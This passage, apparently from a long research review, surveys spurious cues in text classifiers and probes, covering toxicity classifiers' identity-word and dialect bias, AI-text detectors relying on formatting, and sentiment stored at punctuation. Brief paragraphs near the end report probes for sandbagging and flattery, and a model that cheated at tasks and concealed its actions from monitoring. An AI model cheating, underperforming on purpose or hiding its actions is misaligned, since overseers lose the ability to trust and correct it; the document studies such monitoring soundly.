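| Question | Tweet only | Told the dialect | Told the likely race |
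|---|---|---|---|
| Could it be offensive to anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Is it offensive to you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

All the differences from the first column are statistically significant except the one between 26.9% and 23.2%. These differences may overstate the effect of knowing the dialect, because the instructions also told workers that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them. Some workers may have followed this hint, or wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, a possibility that Sap and colleagues raise. About three quarters of the workers were white.

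This problem is harder to fix than the one with the word "gay". Adding harmless examples can help when the existing labels are right but the sample is unbalanced. If annotators wrongly label harmless tweets as offensive, the test set contains the same mistakes, and a classifier that repeats them is scored as correct. New data would also need better labels.

### Worst-group accuracy

Researchers look for faults that don't show up in average accuracy by dividing the test texts into groups, measuring accuracy in each and reporting the lowest result, called the worst-group accuracy. The groups usually combine a label with a cue, so harmless comments that mention Muslims form one group and toxic comments that mention Muslims form another.

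A small group of comments has little effect on a classifier's average accuracy. If toxic comments about one religion make up 1% of a test set and accuracy on them falls from 90% to 59%, the average drops by only 0.31 percentage points.

Much of this research uses comments from Civil Comments, a news-site commenting platform that closed in 2017. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes a set of nearly two million comments, for 450,000 of which people also recorded the groups mentioned. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (Duchêne, Jamet and colleagues, 2023) counts a comment as toxic if more than half its raters did. By this standard, 8.0% of all comments are toxic, compared with 28.3% of those that mention homosexual people, 22.6% of those that mention heterosexual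 people and 21.1% of those that mention transgender people. A program that always answered "harmless" would be right 92% of the time, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

Ravuru and Srivastava's UNMASK study used CivilComments-WILDS, a version of this collection. It has 16 groups, one for each combination of two labels and eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, black and white. BERT's accuracy was 92.6% on average and 59.0% on its worst group. RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy was lower, at 55.7%, although it had relied less than BERT on surface cues in inference tasks.

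BERT was least accurate on toxic comments that mention Christians, so its largest failure was missing abuse rather than raising false alarms. One likely reason is that toxic comments are rare, so training to minimise average error makes a classifier less likely to label any comment toxic. The word "Christian" may do less than "gay" to push it towards the toxic label. Low worst-group accuracy therefore shows that a classifier fails on some group, but doesn't by itself show that identity words trigger false alarms.

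Borkan and colleagues separate the two kinds of error by computing the AUC for selected comments. The scores in the table are combined over the groups that Duchêne and colleagues tested, and are for the version of RoBERTa that performed best in their comparison.

| Toxic comments | Harmless comments | A low AUC indicates | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't mention the group | Mention the group | False alarms about the group | 0.901 |
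| Mention the group | Don't mention the group | Missed abuse of the group | 0.960 |
| Mention the group | Mention the group | Trouble telling abuse of the group from other comments about it | 0.881 |

The gap between 0.901 and 0.960 suggests that mentioning a group raises a comment's score. This is compatible with the abuse BERT missed, because a raised score can still fall below the threshold for calling a comment toxic. The threshold affects accuracy but not the AUC, which measures only the order of the scores.

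### Retraining the last layer on balanced groups

BERT turns a comment into a list of numbers, and the last layer computes a weighted sum of them to get a toxicity score. Even if the weights make identity words count too much, the numbers may still contain enough information to distinguish abuse from a neutral mention of an identity. One repair therefore retrains only the last layer, on more balanced data.

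Researchers sort the training comments into four groups by whether they are toxic and whether they mention sexual orientation. They then draw the same number of comments from each group and refit the weights by logistic regression. In this sample, half of the comments that mention sexual orientation are toxic, and so are half of those that don't. The cue no longer predicts the label, so giving it weight doesn't help the regression fit the data.

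The method normally requires people to label which comments mention which group. Ravuru and Srivastava instead used patterns that UNMASK had found automatically. Six of its ten patterns contained group names, and together they covered all eight identities except male and female. The other four were interjections, frequent use of "you", insults such as "idiot", and words about social issues such as racism. Editing out words about sexual orientation lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by an average of 49 percentage points, although many edits removed several patterns at once.

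Insults are an odd item on a list of spurious cues, because insulting people is a large part of what makes a comment toxic. Removing "idiot" had the largest effect, lowering the probability by 67 points, but a good classifier should do roughly the same if the edited comment is milder.

Retraining the last layer on groups built from these patterns raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% but lowered its average accuracy from 92.6% to 91.0%. RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy rose from 55.7% to 72.1%. An earlier study reported a worst-group accuracy of 70.1% for BERT with hand-labelled groups. The 1.7-point difference is within the variation between training runs, so the automatic groups did about as well as the manual ones.

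Part of the gain probably did not come from identity words. Ravuru and Srivastava also built groups from the ten single words most strongly linked to a label, all of them insults. Retraining on these groups raised the worst-group accuracy to 64.8%, though the result varied widely between runs. Balancing the groups also makes half the training comments toxic, so the classifier becomes more likely to call a comment toxic. That alone would raise worst-group accuracy when the worst group consists of abuse the classifier had missed.

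The method didn't help on MNLI, a natural language inference dataset, where it lowered BERT's accuracy by 3.4 points without making the model more robust. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that BERT already separates toxic from harmless comments well before the last layer, while the cues in natural language inference are spread across three labels in a way that new weights alone can't correct.

### Training beside a model that knows only the cue

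Another fix changes how much the classifier learns from each comment. Researchers first train a small side model whose only input is whether each cue is present. They then train the main classifier together with it, multiplying the two models' probabilities for each label and rescaling the products to add up to one. After training, they discard the side model.

Suppose the side model gives a comment containing "gay" an 80% chance of being toxic, or odds of 4 to 1. If the comment is toxic, the combined answer gives the correct label a probability of 80% even when the main classifier gives even odds, so the main classifier has little left to learn. If the comment is harmless, the main classifier has to give odds of 36 to 1 in favour of "harmless" for the combined answer to give that label a probability of 90%. It can't reach those odds from the word "gay" and has to use other evidence in the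 text. Training therefore concentrates on comments where the word is misleading.

With UNMASK's patterns, this method raised BERT's worst-group accuracy to 66.0%, which was lower than retraining the last layer achieved. With the ten insults, the accuracy reached 69.3%. To find out why the insults did better, Ravuru and Srivastava compared UNMASK's patterns with the average of three simpler ways of finding cues, using the same training method.

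With UNMASK's patterns, the classifier raised fewer false alarms on harmless comments about all eight identities, and its accuracy on them rose by 0.1 to 6.1 points. Comments that mention black or LGBTQ people gained the most. But the classifier missed more toxic comments about all eight identities, and its accuracy on those fell by 0.9 to 5.9 points. The methods' average accuracies over the 16 groups were within 0.6 points of one another.

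Ravuru and Srivastava attribute this to a weaker link between identity and toxicity in the classifier. That makes sense, because when a comment's tone is unclear, a mention of gay people does make abuse more likely in this collection, and a classifier that ignores the mention will miss some of it. But a general shift towards labelling comments harmless would produce the same pattern. Results for comments that mention no group would help to distinguish the two explanations.

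Which error is worse depends on the website. A false alarm takes a little of the moderators' time if they read every flagged comment, but it silences the writer if the site deletes flagged comments automatically. A single worst-group figure can't determine which error a site should try harder to avoid.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation needs training data from at least two sources, called environments, in which the spurious correlation differs in strength, but it doesn't need a list of cues. Suppose 90% of comments containing "gay" are toxic on one forum and 60% on another. The log odds of toxicity are then ln 9, or about 2.2, on the first forum and ln 1.5, or about 0.4, on the second. No single weight for "gay" suits both forums, though one weight would suit an insult that is equally reliable on both. The method favours classifiers whose weights suit every environment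 as well as possible at once, which pushes them to drop the unstable cue.

In practice, training minimises

Σₑ [Rₑ(f) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w·f) at w = 1)²]

where f is the classifier's score and Rₑ is its average loss in environment e. The factor w multiplies all the scores. If the classifier trusts "gay" too much for the second forum, shrinking its scores would reduce the loss there. The slope is then not zero, and the penalty grows. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts.

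Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested invariant risk minimisation on book reviews, news articles and film descriptions. They created spurious cues in three ways, for example by inserting a word that matched the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. They reversed the cue in the test data. The method beat ordinary training in all nine combinations of dataset and type of cue, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On new data where the cue still worked, it did 2.2 to 11.7 points worse.

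They also used a naturally occurring cue, the link between gender and profession in short biographies. They selected training biographies so that gender matched the profession's stereotype 99% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other, then reversed the link in the test. Average accuracy over ten pairs of professions was 43.4% with ordinary training and 78.8% with the invariant method. For attorneys and paralegals, accuracy rose from 8.4% to only 47.1%, which is no better than guessing.

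In a third experiment, they inserted "Morgan Freeman" mostly into positive film reviews and "Adam Sandler" mostly into negative ones. After ordinary training, accuracy was 87.0% when the name agreed with the verdict and 57.4% when it was misleading. A strong penalty narrowed the gap to 72.6% versus 67.1%, but accuracy on reviews without an inserted name fell from 75.9% to 71.6%. A weaker penalty reduced accuracy less, but the classifier still relied more on the names.

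None of these experiments used toxic comments, and Grunenwald and colleagues trained only the last layer of a small language model. They also chose environments in which the strength of the cue varied. If the cue is equally strong everywhere, the method reduces to ordinary training, and existing data sources may not differ enough in this respect. Grunenwald and colleagues note that the original WILDS study found no consistent advantage for the method over ordinary training. The problem is worse for dialect if annotators misjudge African American English to the same degree in every collection, because the false link between dialect and toxicity is then stable and the method would not remove it.

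### Correcting a language model's answers

Larger language models that classify texts from instructions alone can have the same fault. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) asked LLaMA 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, whether hospital discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases. They chose diseases whose diagnosis, in their view, does not depend on gender. Swapping a single gender word changed the answer in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease.

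Their repair leaves the model's weights unchanged. It compares the model's preference for "yes" or "no" at an early and a late stage of its computation and, depending on the change, strengthens that preference, opposes it or leaves the answer alone. This corrected 17.7% of the wrong answers and made 1.3% of the right ones wrong. For hypertension, the disease most affected by the gender swap, the share of answers that changed fell from 53.5% to 38.0%. Applying a correction to every document instead of selectively raised the share of correct "yes" answers that became wrong from 0.1% to 6.4%.

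## Probes that read punctuation, inserted words and prompt format

A language model may contain information about a text that doesn't appear in its answer. To look for it, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that receives the model's activations instead of the text. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained probes for 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a headline ran on a front page. They ran each text through Google's open language model Gemma 2 9B and recorded the activations at the last token. The model has processed the whole text by then, so these activations can carry information from any part of it.

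The usual probe is a logistic regression, which most often came out best when they compared five methods. It calculates

P(yes) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a constant. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any sum into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose there are only two activations, 2 and −1, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5, and b is −0.5. The sum is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, and the probability of "yes" is 0.88. Training adjusts the weights and the constant on labelled texts, here at most 1,024 per task, and leaves the language model unchanged.

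A linear probe computes the same kind of weighted sum that researchers used to classify film reviews in 2002, but its inputs are a model's activations. It has the same weakness, because activations can reflect a text's punctuation, length and layout as well as its meaning.

### Information that a model contains and information that it uses

An accurate probe shows that a property can be calculated from the activations. The model may never make that calculation, or the result may have no effect on its answer. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answers change.

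Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, studied two small models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. They started from 7,417 texts, each labelled with one of eight emotions, such as joy or anger. For each emotion they computed a direction, which is the average activations for texts with that emotion minus the average for the other seven. They then gave each tweet eight scores, one for how far its activations lie along each direction. A probe given only these scores correctly classified 88.7% of tweets as positive or negative for the smaller model and 90.7% for the larger one. With random directions, accuracy was 53% and 54%.

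Khan and colleagues then removed the part of the activations that lay along the emotion directions and had the models classify tweets themselves. Accuracy fell from about 87% to 78% in both models, but by less than one percentage point when they removed the same number of random directions. This comparison was unfair because removing the emotion directions disturbed the activations more. It removed 4.7% of their squared length in the smaller model and 8.1% in the larger one, compared with less than 1% for random directions. When they scaled down the removal to cause the same disturbance, removing the emotion directions lowered accuracy by only 2.4 and 1.1 points more than removing random ones.

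Because the disturbance grows with the square of the share removed, matching it meant removing only about 40% of the emotion component in the smaller model (√(0.77/4.66) ≈ 0.41) and 20% in the larger. These small figures therefore don't show that the models hardly use the emotion directions. The models seem to use something along these directions when they classify tweets, but it may not be emotion, because the directions overlap heavily with the one that separates positive from negative tweets. They also use other information, since 78% accuracy is still far above the 50% expected from guessing. On sentences from film reviews, the matched removal lowered accuracy more than the random one did, but the difference was less than 0.7 points and could be due to chance.

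### Full stops at the end of ChatGPT's texts

A probe can also detect something other than the property it is named after. One of the 113 tasks was to distinguish texts written by people from those written by ChatGPT. For this and the other tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of numbers called features. Nearly all of these are zero for any given token. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept, so that people can see what a probe relies on.

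A single feature separated ChatGPT's texts from human ones with an AUC of 0.82. A language model asked to describe the feature from examples called it "statistical or numerical data and measurements", but the researchers found that it was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. They also found that ChatGPT's texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human ones in a space.

The probe took its input from the activations at the last token, where this cue appeared. Those activations reflect the preceding text, but they also depend on the token itself. If the probe had used an average over all tokens, one full stop at the end would presumably have mattered much less.

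An ordinary logistic regression probe on the activations had learned the same cue, so the sparse autoencoder was not the cause. Kantamneni and colleagues ran the probe on 2.8 million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text, and listed the ten tokens with the highest average scores. Six of them contained a full stop. This shows that the probe responds to punctuation, but not how much of its accuracy comes from the way texts end. Testing it again with the final full stops and spaces deleted from all the texts would give a better estimate.

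Several other tasks had similar problems. On three tasks about the topic of a news article, the same feature reached an AUC of about 0.99, apparently because it responded to the length of the text. Another feature identified questions about causes with an AUC of 0.95 and was most active on questions beginning with "Why". The researchers list this feature as potentially spurious, which seems too strict. Questions beginning with "why" usually ask about a cause, so the word is fair evidence, whereas a space at the end of a text is weak evidence of who wrote it.

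### Formatting cues in later work on AI-text detection

Voznyuk and Grabovoy's *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) reports a much stronger cue in three collections of scientific abstracts. The human abstracts came from the preprint site arXiv and kept their original line breaks, typically after 76 characters, while the language models mostly returned theirs as one long block. In two of the collections, every human abstract contained a double space, compared with about 2% of the machine-written ones. In one of them, checking for a double space classified 99% of the abstracts correctly.

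A logistic regression on 27 surface features, none of which depended on which words appeared, reached F1 scores between 0.95 and 1.00 on the three collections. DeBERTa, a language model trained as a detector on the same data, scored between 0.77 and 0.82. Its tokeniser discards extra spaces and line breaks, which were the strongest cue, before the model receives the text. A detector can therefore score lower on these benchmarks because its input lacks that cue.

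To test whether existing detectors use such formatting, Voznyuk and Grabovoy gave machine-written abstracts the line breaks, double spaces, curly quotation marks and dashes typical of the human ones. A program confirmed that no letters or digits changed. Because any reformatting might change a detector's output, they also reformatted the same abstracts in the typical machine style as a control. The table gives averages over the three collections for three public detectors, none trained on these data. The last two columns show the effect of the human formatting beyond that of the control.

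| Detector | Machine abstracts recognised at first | Of those, share then called human | Average drop in machine score (scale 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT detector based on RoBERTa | 38% | 49% | 0.225 |
| OpenAI's detector for GPT-2 | 44% | 31% | 0.132 |
| RADAR | 27% | 12% | none |

The share of reversed decisions may exaggerate the effect, since it covers only abstracts that the detector had recognised as machine-written, and formatting may have been the reason for some of those decisions. The average drop in score is the better measure because it covers all the machine-written abstracts. RADAR, which was trained against a program that paraphrases texts to fool it, shows no drop.

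A collection of paper introductions is a useful check because its machine-written texts have line breaks more often than the human ones. Removing these breaks to match the human formatting raised the ChatGPT detector's machine score by 0.171, so this detector does seem to treat unbroken text as a sign of machine writing.

The obvious remedy is to standardise spaces, line breaks, quotation marks and dashes before training. This raised F1 from 0.33 to 0.65 for detectors trained on the collections with the cue and tested on collections without it. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) describes similar cleaning, which normalises punctuation in human texts and removes repeated spaces, web addresses and emojis.

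Cleaning can also create new cues. *CrisisFake* (2026), which examines AI-written posts about disasters, reports that deleting user names found only in the AI texts left a retweet marker without a name in 10.8% of those texts and in none of the human posts. Em dashes appeared in 21.3% of the AI texts written with an emotional framing but in 0.3% of the other AI texts, a lower rate than in the human posts. A detector that learned to rely on em dashes from this data would mostly be detecting the emotional framing in the prompts.

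*SV-Detect* (2026) compares a detector with a classifier limited to recognisable surface features, such as em dashes, curly quotation marks and spaces before full stops. This comparison serves the same purpose as the partial-input baselines for inference datasets. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) concludes that many detectors distinguish between particular collections of text but don't reliably identify machine authorship.

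Formatting can sometimes be a valid cue for detecting AI text. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, built detectors from features with plain-language descriptions, so that a person can see what a decision was based on. Their detectors were almost perfect on academic peer reviews, and some of the most useful features concerned formatting. One feature, for double colons after bold headings, was active in over 54,000 reviews by GPT-4o and in 11 by people. They argue that a formatting habit may be legitimate evidence if AI texts show it consistently across contexts, and would leave the decision to whoever checks the detector.

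This seems right, because the task is to identify the writer and writers have formatting habits. The line breaks in the abstracts fail the test because they depend on how someone stored the file. The double colons may pass it for GPT-4o with a particular set of prompts, but a reviewer could quickly remove them.

The same study also shows how much a detector's performance can depend on the texts it was trained on. Gemma 2 2B, retrained as a detector, had an F1 score of 98.0 (out of 100) on texts like those in its training collection and 75.2 on a separate test set. A classifier that used features of the original model, without this retraining, fell only from 91.4 to 88.9.

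### A random word in place of a belief

Nobody has reliable labels for what a language model believes, as opposed to what people believe. Burns and colleagues therefore proposed a way to train a probe without labels, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It makes two versions of each question, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It then adjusts the activations so that the two sets of versions have the same average and spread, which is meant to hide the added word itself. If p(x⁺) and p(x⁻) are the probe's outputs for the two versions, training minimises the sum over all questions of

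[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero if the outputs add up to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second penalises a probe that outputs 0.5 for every statement. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, compared with 0.25 for outputs of 0.5 and 0.5. Burns and colleagues expected that few properties other than truth would satisfy both conditions.

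Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can minimize the loss used in contrast-consistent search (CCS) by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could output 1 for the "Yes" version and 0 for the "No" version of every question that mentions an animal, and the reverse for all other questions. Its loss would be zero whatever the right answers are. The loss therefore doesn't favor truth over other properties, and what the probe learns depends on which properties are easiest to find in the activations.

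To show that this happens in practice, they used film reviews from IMDb and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. They put each review in two prompts, and ended one by stating that its sentiment was positive and the other by stating that it was negative. They then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. They tested CCS and two simpler methods that don't use labels, PCA and k-means. PCA finds the direction in which the differences between the paired prompts vary most, and k-means sorts the reviews into two clusters. They ran each method with 50 random seeds.

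All three methods identified sentiment well on the ordinary prompts. With the random words added, their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, the same as guessing. The two simpler methods mostly separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead. CCS gave mixed results, but in many runs it separated the two words with 100% accuracy.

Both versions of a review end in the same word, so a CCS probe that detected only "Banana" would give them the same output and incur a high loss. The probe therefore has to combine the word with the stated sentiment. For example, it can output 1 for "positive" and 0 for "negative" when the prompt ends in "Banana", and the reverse when it ends in "Shed". The final step of CCS averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which leaves a classifier for the inserted word.

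A logistic regression trained on labels worked well in all the experiments, so the activations still contained information about the reviews' sentiment. The inserted words had interfered with the search for it. The experiment gives no evidence that Chinchilla itself confused those words with sentiment.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that real datasets don't contain random words like these, so they also tried a more natural prompt. It introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews with whom everyone agrees, and stated after each review whether Alice thought it was positive or negative, with her opinion chosen at random. The methods without labels now predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. With a model trained to follow instructions, the result was similarly clear only when Alice repeated her opinion several times.

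The researchers point out that the probe may only detect whether two words in the prompt match. The prompt contains "positive" or "negative" twice, once as Alice's view and once as the stated answer. A match between them would be a surface cue much like the shared words in inference datasets. This explanation is simpler than the probes having found what Alice believes, though the researchers also worry that a method meant to find a model's beliefs could find a character's instead.

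In a third experiment, the prompt never stated Alice's opinion of the text being classified. The task was to name a text's topic, and in the worked examples Alice always gave the wrong answer for texts about companies because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes also gave the wrong answer for texts about companies, but did well on other topics. The two simpler methods mostly stayed accurate. The problem can therefore occur without an inserted word, though it was weaker in this experiment.

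Burns has also offered the defence that if only a few properties in a model behave like beliefs, researchers could find them all and work out which one represents the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there would be so few, since a model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what many groups of people believe. Neither side has counted these properties. Using labels avoids finding the wrong property, but the labels record what people think is true, which could differ from the model's beliefs in exactly the cases that matter.

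### Three datasets in place of three kinds of reasoning

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) examined a probe that was trained with labels and made no mistakes. They gave Qwen3-14B, an open model, 250 questions from each of three datasets, each representing a different kind of reasoning.

| Kind of reasoning | Dataset | Task | Answer options |
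|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive | LogiQA 2.0 | Apply rules to a passage | 4 |
| Inductive | ARC-Challenge | Answer a science question | 4 |
| Abductive | αNLI | Choose the best explanation for two observations | 2 |

A probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. But each kind came from only one dataset, so a probe that recognised the datasets by vocabulary or layout would have got the same score.

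The researchers tried to remove this confound by predicting the activations from the dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted these predictions from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe's accuracy was about 33.5%, and they conclude that format entirely explains the original result.

That conclusion is too strong, because each kind of reasoning comes from its own dataset. Suppose that Qwen3 did recognise kinds of reasoning, and that one activation averaged 5 for deductive questions, 2 for inductive ones and −1 for abductive ones. Predicting this activation from the dataset would give exactly those averages, and subtracting the predictions would leave an average of zero for all three kinds, removing the differences the probe relied on. Accuracy would therefore have fallen to chance whether the original probe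 had detected reasoning or format. Sahoo and colleagues concede that the method may remove real information about reasoning, and they leave for later a test that subtracts only the effects of option count and response length.

Their other checks on format are inconclusive. A probe still distinguished the two datasets with four options almost perfectly, so the number of options can't be the whole explanation. They also report that the number of options alone predicts the kind of reasoning with 33.3% accuracy, which looks like an error. Every question with two options is abductive, and answering "deductive" for the rest would be right half the time, so this rule would classify 500 of the 750 questions correctly, or 66.7%.

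All the prompts ended with the same words, unlike the texts in the ChatGPT task, so the last token itself did not help the probe tell them apart. This probably explains why the probe did little better than chance in the early layers, before later layers had moved information from the rest of the question to the last token.

Two further experiments looked for differences in how the model reasons. In the first, a program compared each written answer with descriptions of the three kinds of reasoning, and the intended kind was the closest match for 42.5% of the answers. The researchers call this only marginally above chance (33.3%), but it is about five standard errors above chance if they counted all 750 answers. The result may still reflect subject matter, since answers to science questions could resemble the description of inductive reasoning regardless of how the model reached them.

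The second experiment shifted the model's activations from the average for one kind of reasoning towards the average for another, on at most 15 questions the model had got wrong. This corrected 40.0% of the answers. Random shifts of the same size corrected 31.7%, and 5 of the 20 random directions did at least as well as the tested one. With so few questions, the test could have missed a real effect.

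So the 100% accuracy isn't evidence that Qwen3 represents different kinds of reasoning, but the experiments don't show that it lacks such representations either. A better test would use different kinds of reasoning within one dataset, as the researchers also suggest, or try the probe on new datasets, since a probe that detects deduction should also work on data it wasn't trained on.

Probes meant to catch misbehaviour can have a similar weakness. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (ICML 2026) reports that the AUC of probes for deliberate underperformance, flattery and bias fell by 0.08 to 0.38 after the researchers filtered out text that gave the behaviour away.

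### What emotion probes measure

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic derived directions for 171 emotions from stories that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written about them, and found that pushing the model along these directions changed its behaviour. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that the directions may track situations that people describe in emotional language. The "desperation" signal in a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, rose while it was failing at a task and dropped when it found a way out, even by cheating. The signal could reflect a state like desperation, or it could track whether the model has any options left. Peiris also notes that pushing Sonnet 4.5 towards desperation made it cheat more without making its text sound desperate, though this is weak evidence, since a state could affect choices without affecting tone. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*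 (2026) rules out the simpler explanation that the directions reflect quirks of Claude or its stories. With stories from two other models, the main direction of variation among the emotions in two open models still ran roughly from negative to positive (correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83). But this doesn't answer Peiris, because a story about desperation will usually describe a desperate situation, whoever writes it. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) finds that such directions reliably pick out emotional passages, but the highest-scoring tokens often aren't the ones that express the emotion. Peiris proposes applying the emotion probes to recorded episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed what it was doing, where other tools had found features for concealment and strategic manipulation. If the emotion probes stayed flat while those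 features were active, monitoring a model's emotions would miss some of the behaviour it is meant to catch.

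## Sentiment that a language model stores at commas

A probe that responds to full stops may be detecting a formatting habit, as with ChatGPT's texts, but it may also be detecting meaning that the model took from the sentence. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* that several language models store part of a sentence's sentiment at its commas and full stops and use it later. They published a revised version as *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (2024).

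In each of its layers, a language model computes activations for every token. Components called attention heads copy information to a token only from earlier ones, so the comma in "Jack hates parties, and avoids them" can receive information about "hates" but not about "avoids". The comma is also the first token that shows the clause "Jack hates parties" is complete.

### A direction found from sixty adjectives

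To find where a model represents sentiment, Tigges and colleagues wrote short reviews from a template, such as "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it. Conclusion: This movie is". They recorded the model's activations at each of 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives and looked for a direction that separates the two groups. One method subtracted the average activation for negative adjectives from the average for positive ones, much as Khan and colleagues did for emotions. Another was k-means, which doesn't require labeling the adjectives as positive or negative.

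In Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, five methods gave similar directions. Their cosine similarities, which are 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.70 to almost 1. A random direction never scored above 0.02. The methods agreed less in some other models, and in StableLM-3B the directions from two of the methods had a similarity of only 0.30.

A token's sentiment score is how far its activations lie along the direction. To check the scores on ordinary web text, the researchers took the tokens with the most extreme scores in GPT-2 small and used GPT-4 to classify their sentiment in context. GPT-4's labels matched the scores for 81% to 91% of these tokens, depending on the method.

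A dictionary of positive and negative words might do about as well on that check, but it would fail on negation. In "You never fail. Don't doubt it. I don't like you", the first layers of GPT-2 small give "fail" and "doubt" negative scores and "like" a positive one. A few layers later, all three scores have changed sign. Scores measured with the k-means direction changed in the same way in 26 of 27 similar examples. Pang and colleagues tried to get this effect in 2002 by tagging the words after a negation, whereas GPT-2 learned it from predicting text. One of its neurons is active on "hesitate" after a negation, and another on "but" after "not bad".

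### Swapping sentiment between two texts

To test whether the model uses this information, Tigges and colleagues replaced the sentiment score in one text with the score from another and left the rest of the activations alone. If a and b are the activations at matching tokens and d is the direction, scaled to length 1, the new activations are

a′ = a + (b · d − a · d) d

Suppose the vector a contains only two activations, (2, 1), and the direction d is (0.6, 0.8). The score of a is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. If the other text has a score of −1, the swap subtracts 3 × (0.6, 0.8) from a and gives (0.2, −1.4), whose score is 0.12 − 1.12 = −1. The swap doesn't change the part of a at right angles to d.

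In Pythia-1.4b, the best direction reversed the model's choice between positive and negative words in all the template reviews, whose adjectives had not been used to find that direction. The researchers then swapped scores between 460 pairs of phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the film-review collection behind SST-2. This reversed the model's answer for 53.5% of the pairs, compared with 0.6% for a random direction.

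The results depended heavily on the method used to find the direction. The best direction came from distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction until swapping activations along it has the largest possible effect on the output. The k-means direction reversed only 14.8% of the answers on the film phrases. Tigges and colleagues warn that the search can overfit and push activations outside their normal range. They also reported only the best layer for each method, which somewhat inflates all the results. Still, the search used only the template reviews, so its success on phrases by real reviewers is good evidence that the model uses this direction.

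### Stories about people who love or hate parties

The comma experiments used short stories about two people. In one, Carl "hates parties" and avoids them, while Jack "loves parties" and goes to as many as he can. One day both receive an invitation to a gala. The story ends with "Jack feels very", and the model has to continue with a word such as "excited" or "nervous". Pythia-2.8b was the smallest model that could do this task.

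When researchers traced the information, they found that two important attention heads drew mainly on the comma after "Jack loves parties" and passed information to the second "Jack" and to "feels". Other heads then used that information at those two words to predict the next word. This route is longer than the obvious one, which would be to look back from the last word directly to "loves".

Tigges and colleagues measured how much sentiment information passed through the punctuation by reversing the preferences, for example changing "John hates parties," to "John loves parties," and swapping activations between the two versions. In an attention head, the attention pattern determines how strongly a token draws on each earlier token, and the value is what each earlier token passes on. The researchers swapped only the values and kept the patterns fixed, because the model could otherwise have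 stopped drawing on the altered commas.

Changing only the values at the words before the comma lowered the gap between the model's scores for "excited" and "nervous" by 38%. Changing only those at the punctuation lowered it by 37%, and changing all the values lowered it by 75%, so about half the effect passed through the punctuation. The paper's 2023 version describes the punctuation change as a swap at the two commas alone, but the 2024 version specifies two commas and two full stops.

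The researchers repeated the experiment with six more models. In the table, a fall of more than 100% means that the model came to give the other word a higher probability.

| Model | All values changed | Only words before the comma | Only commas and full stops | Punctuation as a share of the full effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8b | −75% | −38% | −37% | 49% |
| Pythia-6.9b | −152% | −46% | −68% | 45% |
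| Mistral-7b | −155% | −16% | −100% | 65% |
| Gemma-2b | −152% | −68% | −42% | 28% |
| Gemma-7b | −120% | −42% | −52% | 43% |
| Qwen-1.8b | −181% | −71% | −72% | 40% |
| Qwen-7b | −145% | −32% | −36% | 25% |

Punctuation accounted for between a quarter and two thirds of the full effect, depending on the model. The two partial effects added up to the full effect only in Pythia-2.8b, and in Qwen-7b they made up less than half of it. The rest may come from the words after the comma, such as "avoids them", or from tokens that have an effect only in combination.

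In another version of the stories, the sentence "John loves parties." ended in a full stop, and the researchers inserted irrelevant text after it, for example about a red hat that John wears while cycling. Without this text, changing the value at the full stop had 0.29 times the effect of changing the words before it. The ratio rose to 0.63 with 10 inserted tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models may rely more on such summaries as texts get longer. But they give only the ratio, which would also rise if the effect of the words shrank and the effect of the full stop stayed the same.

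### Commas in real film reviews

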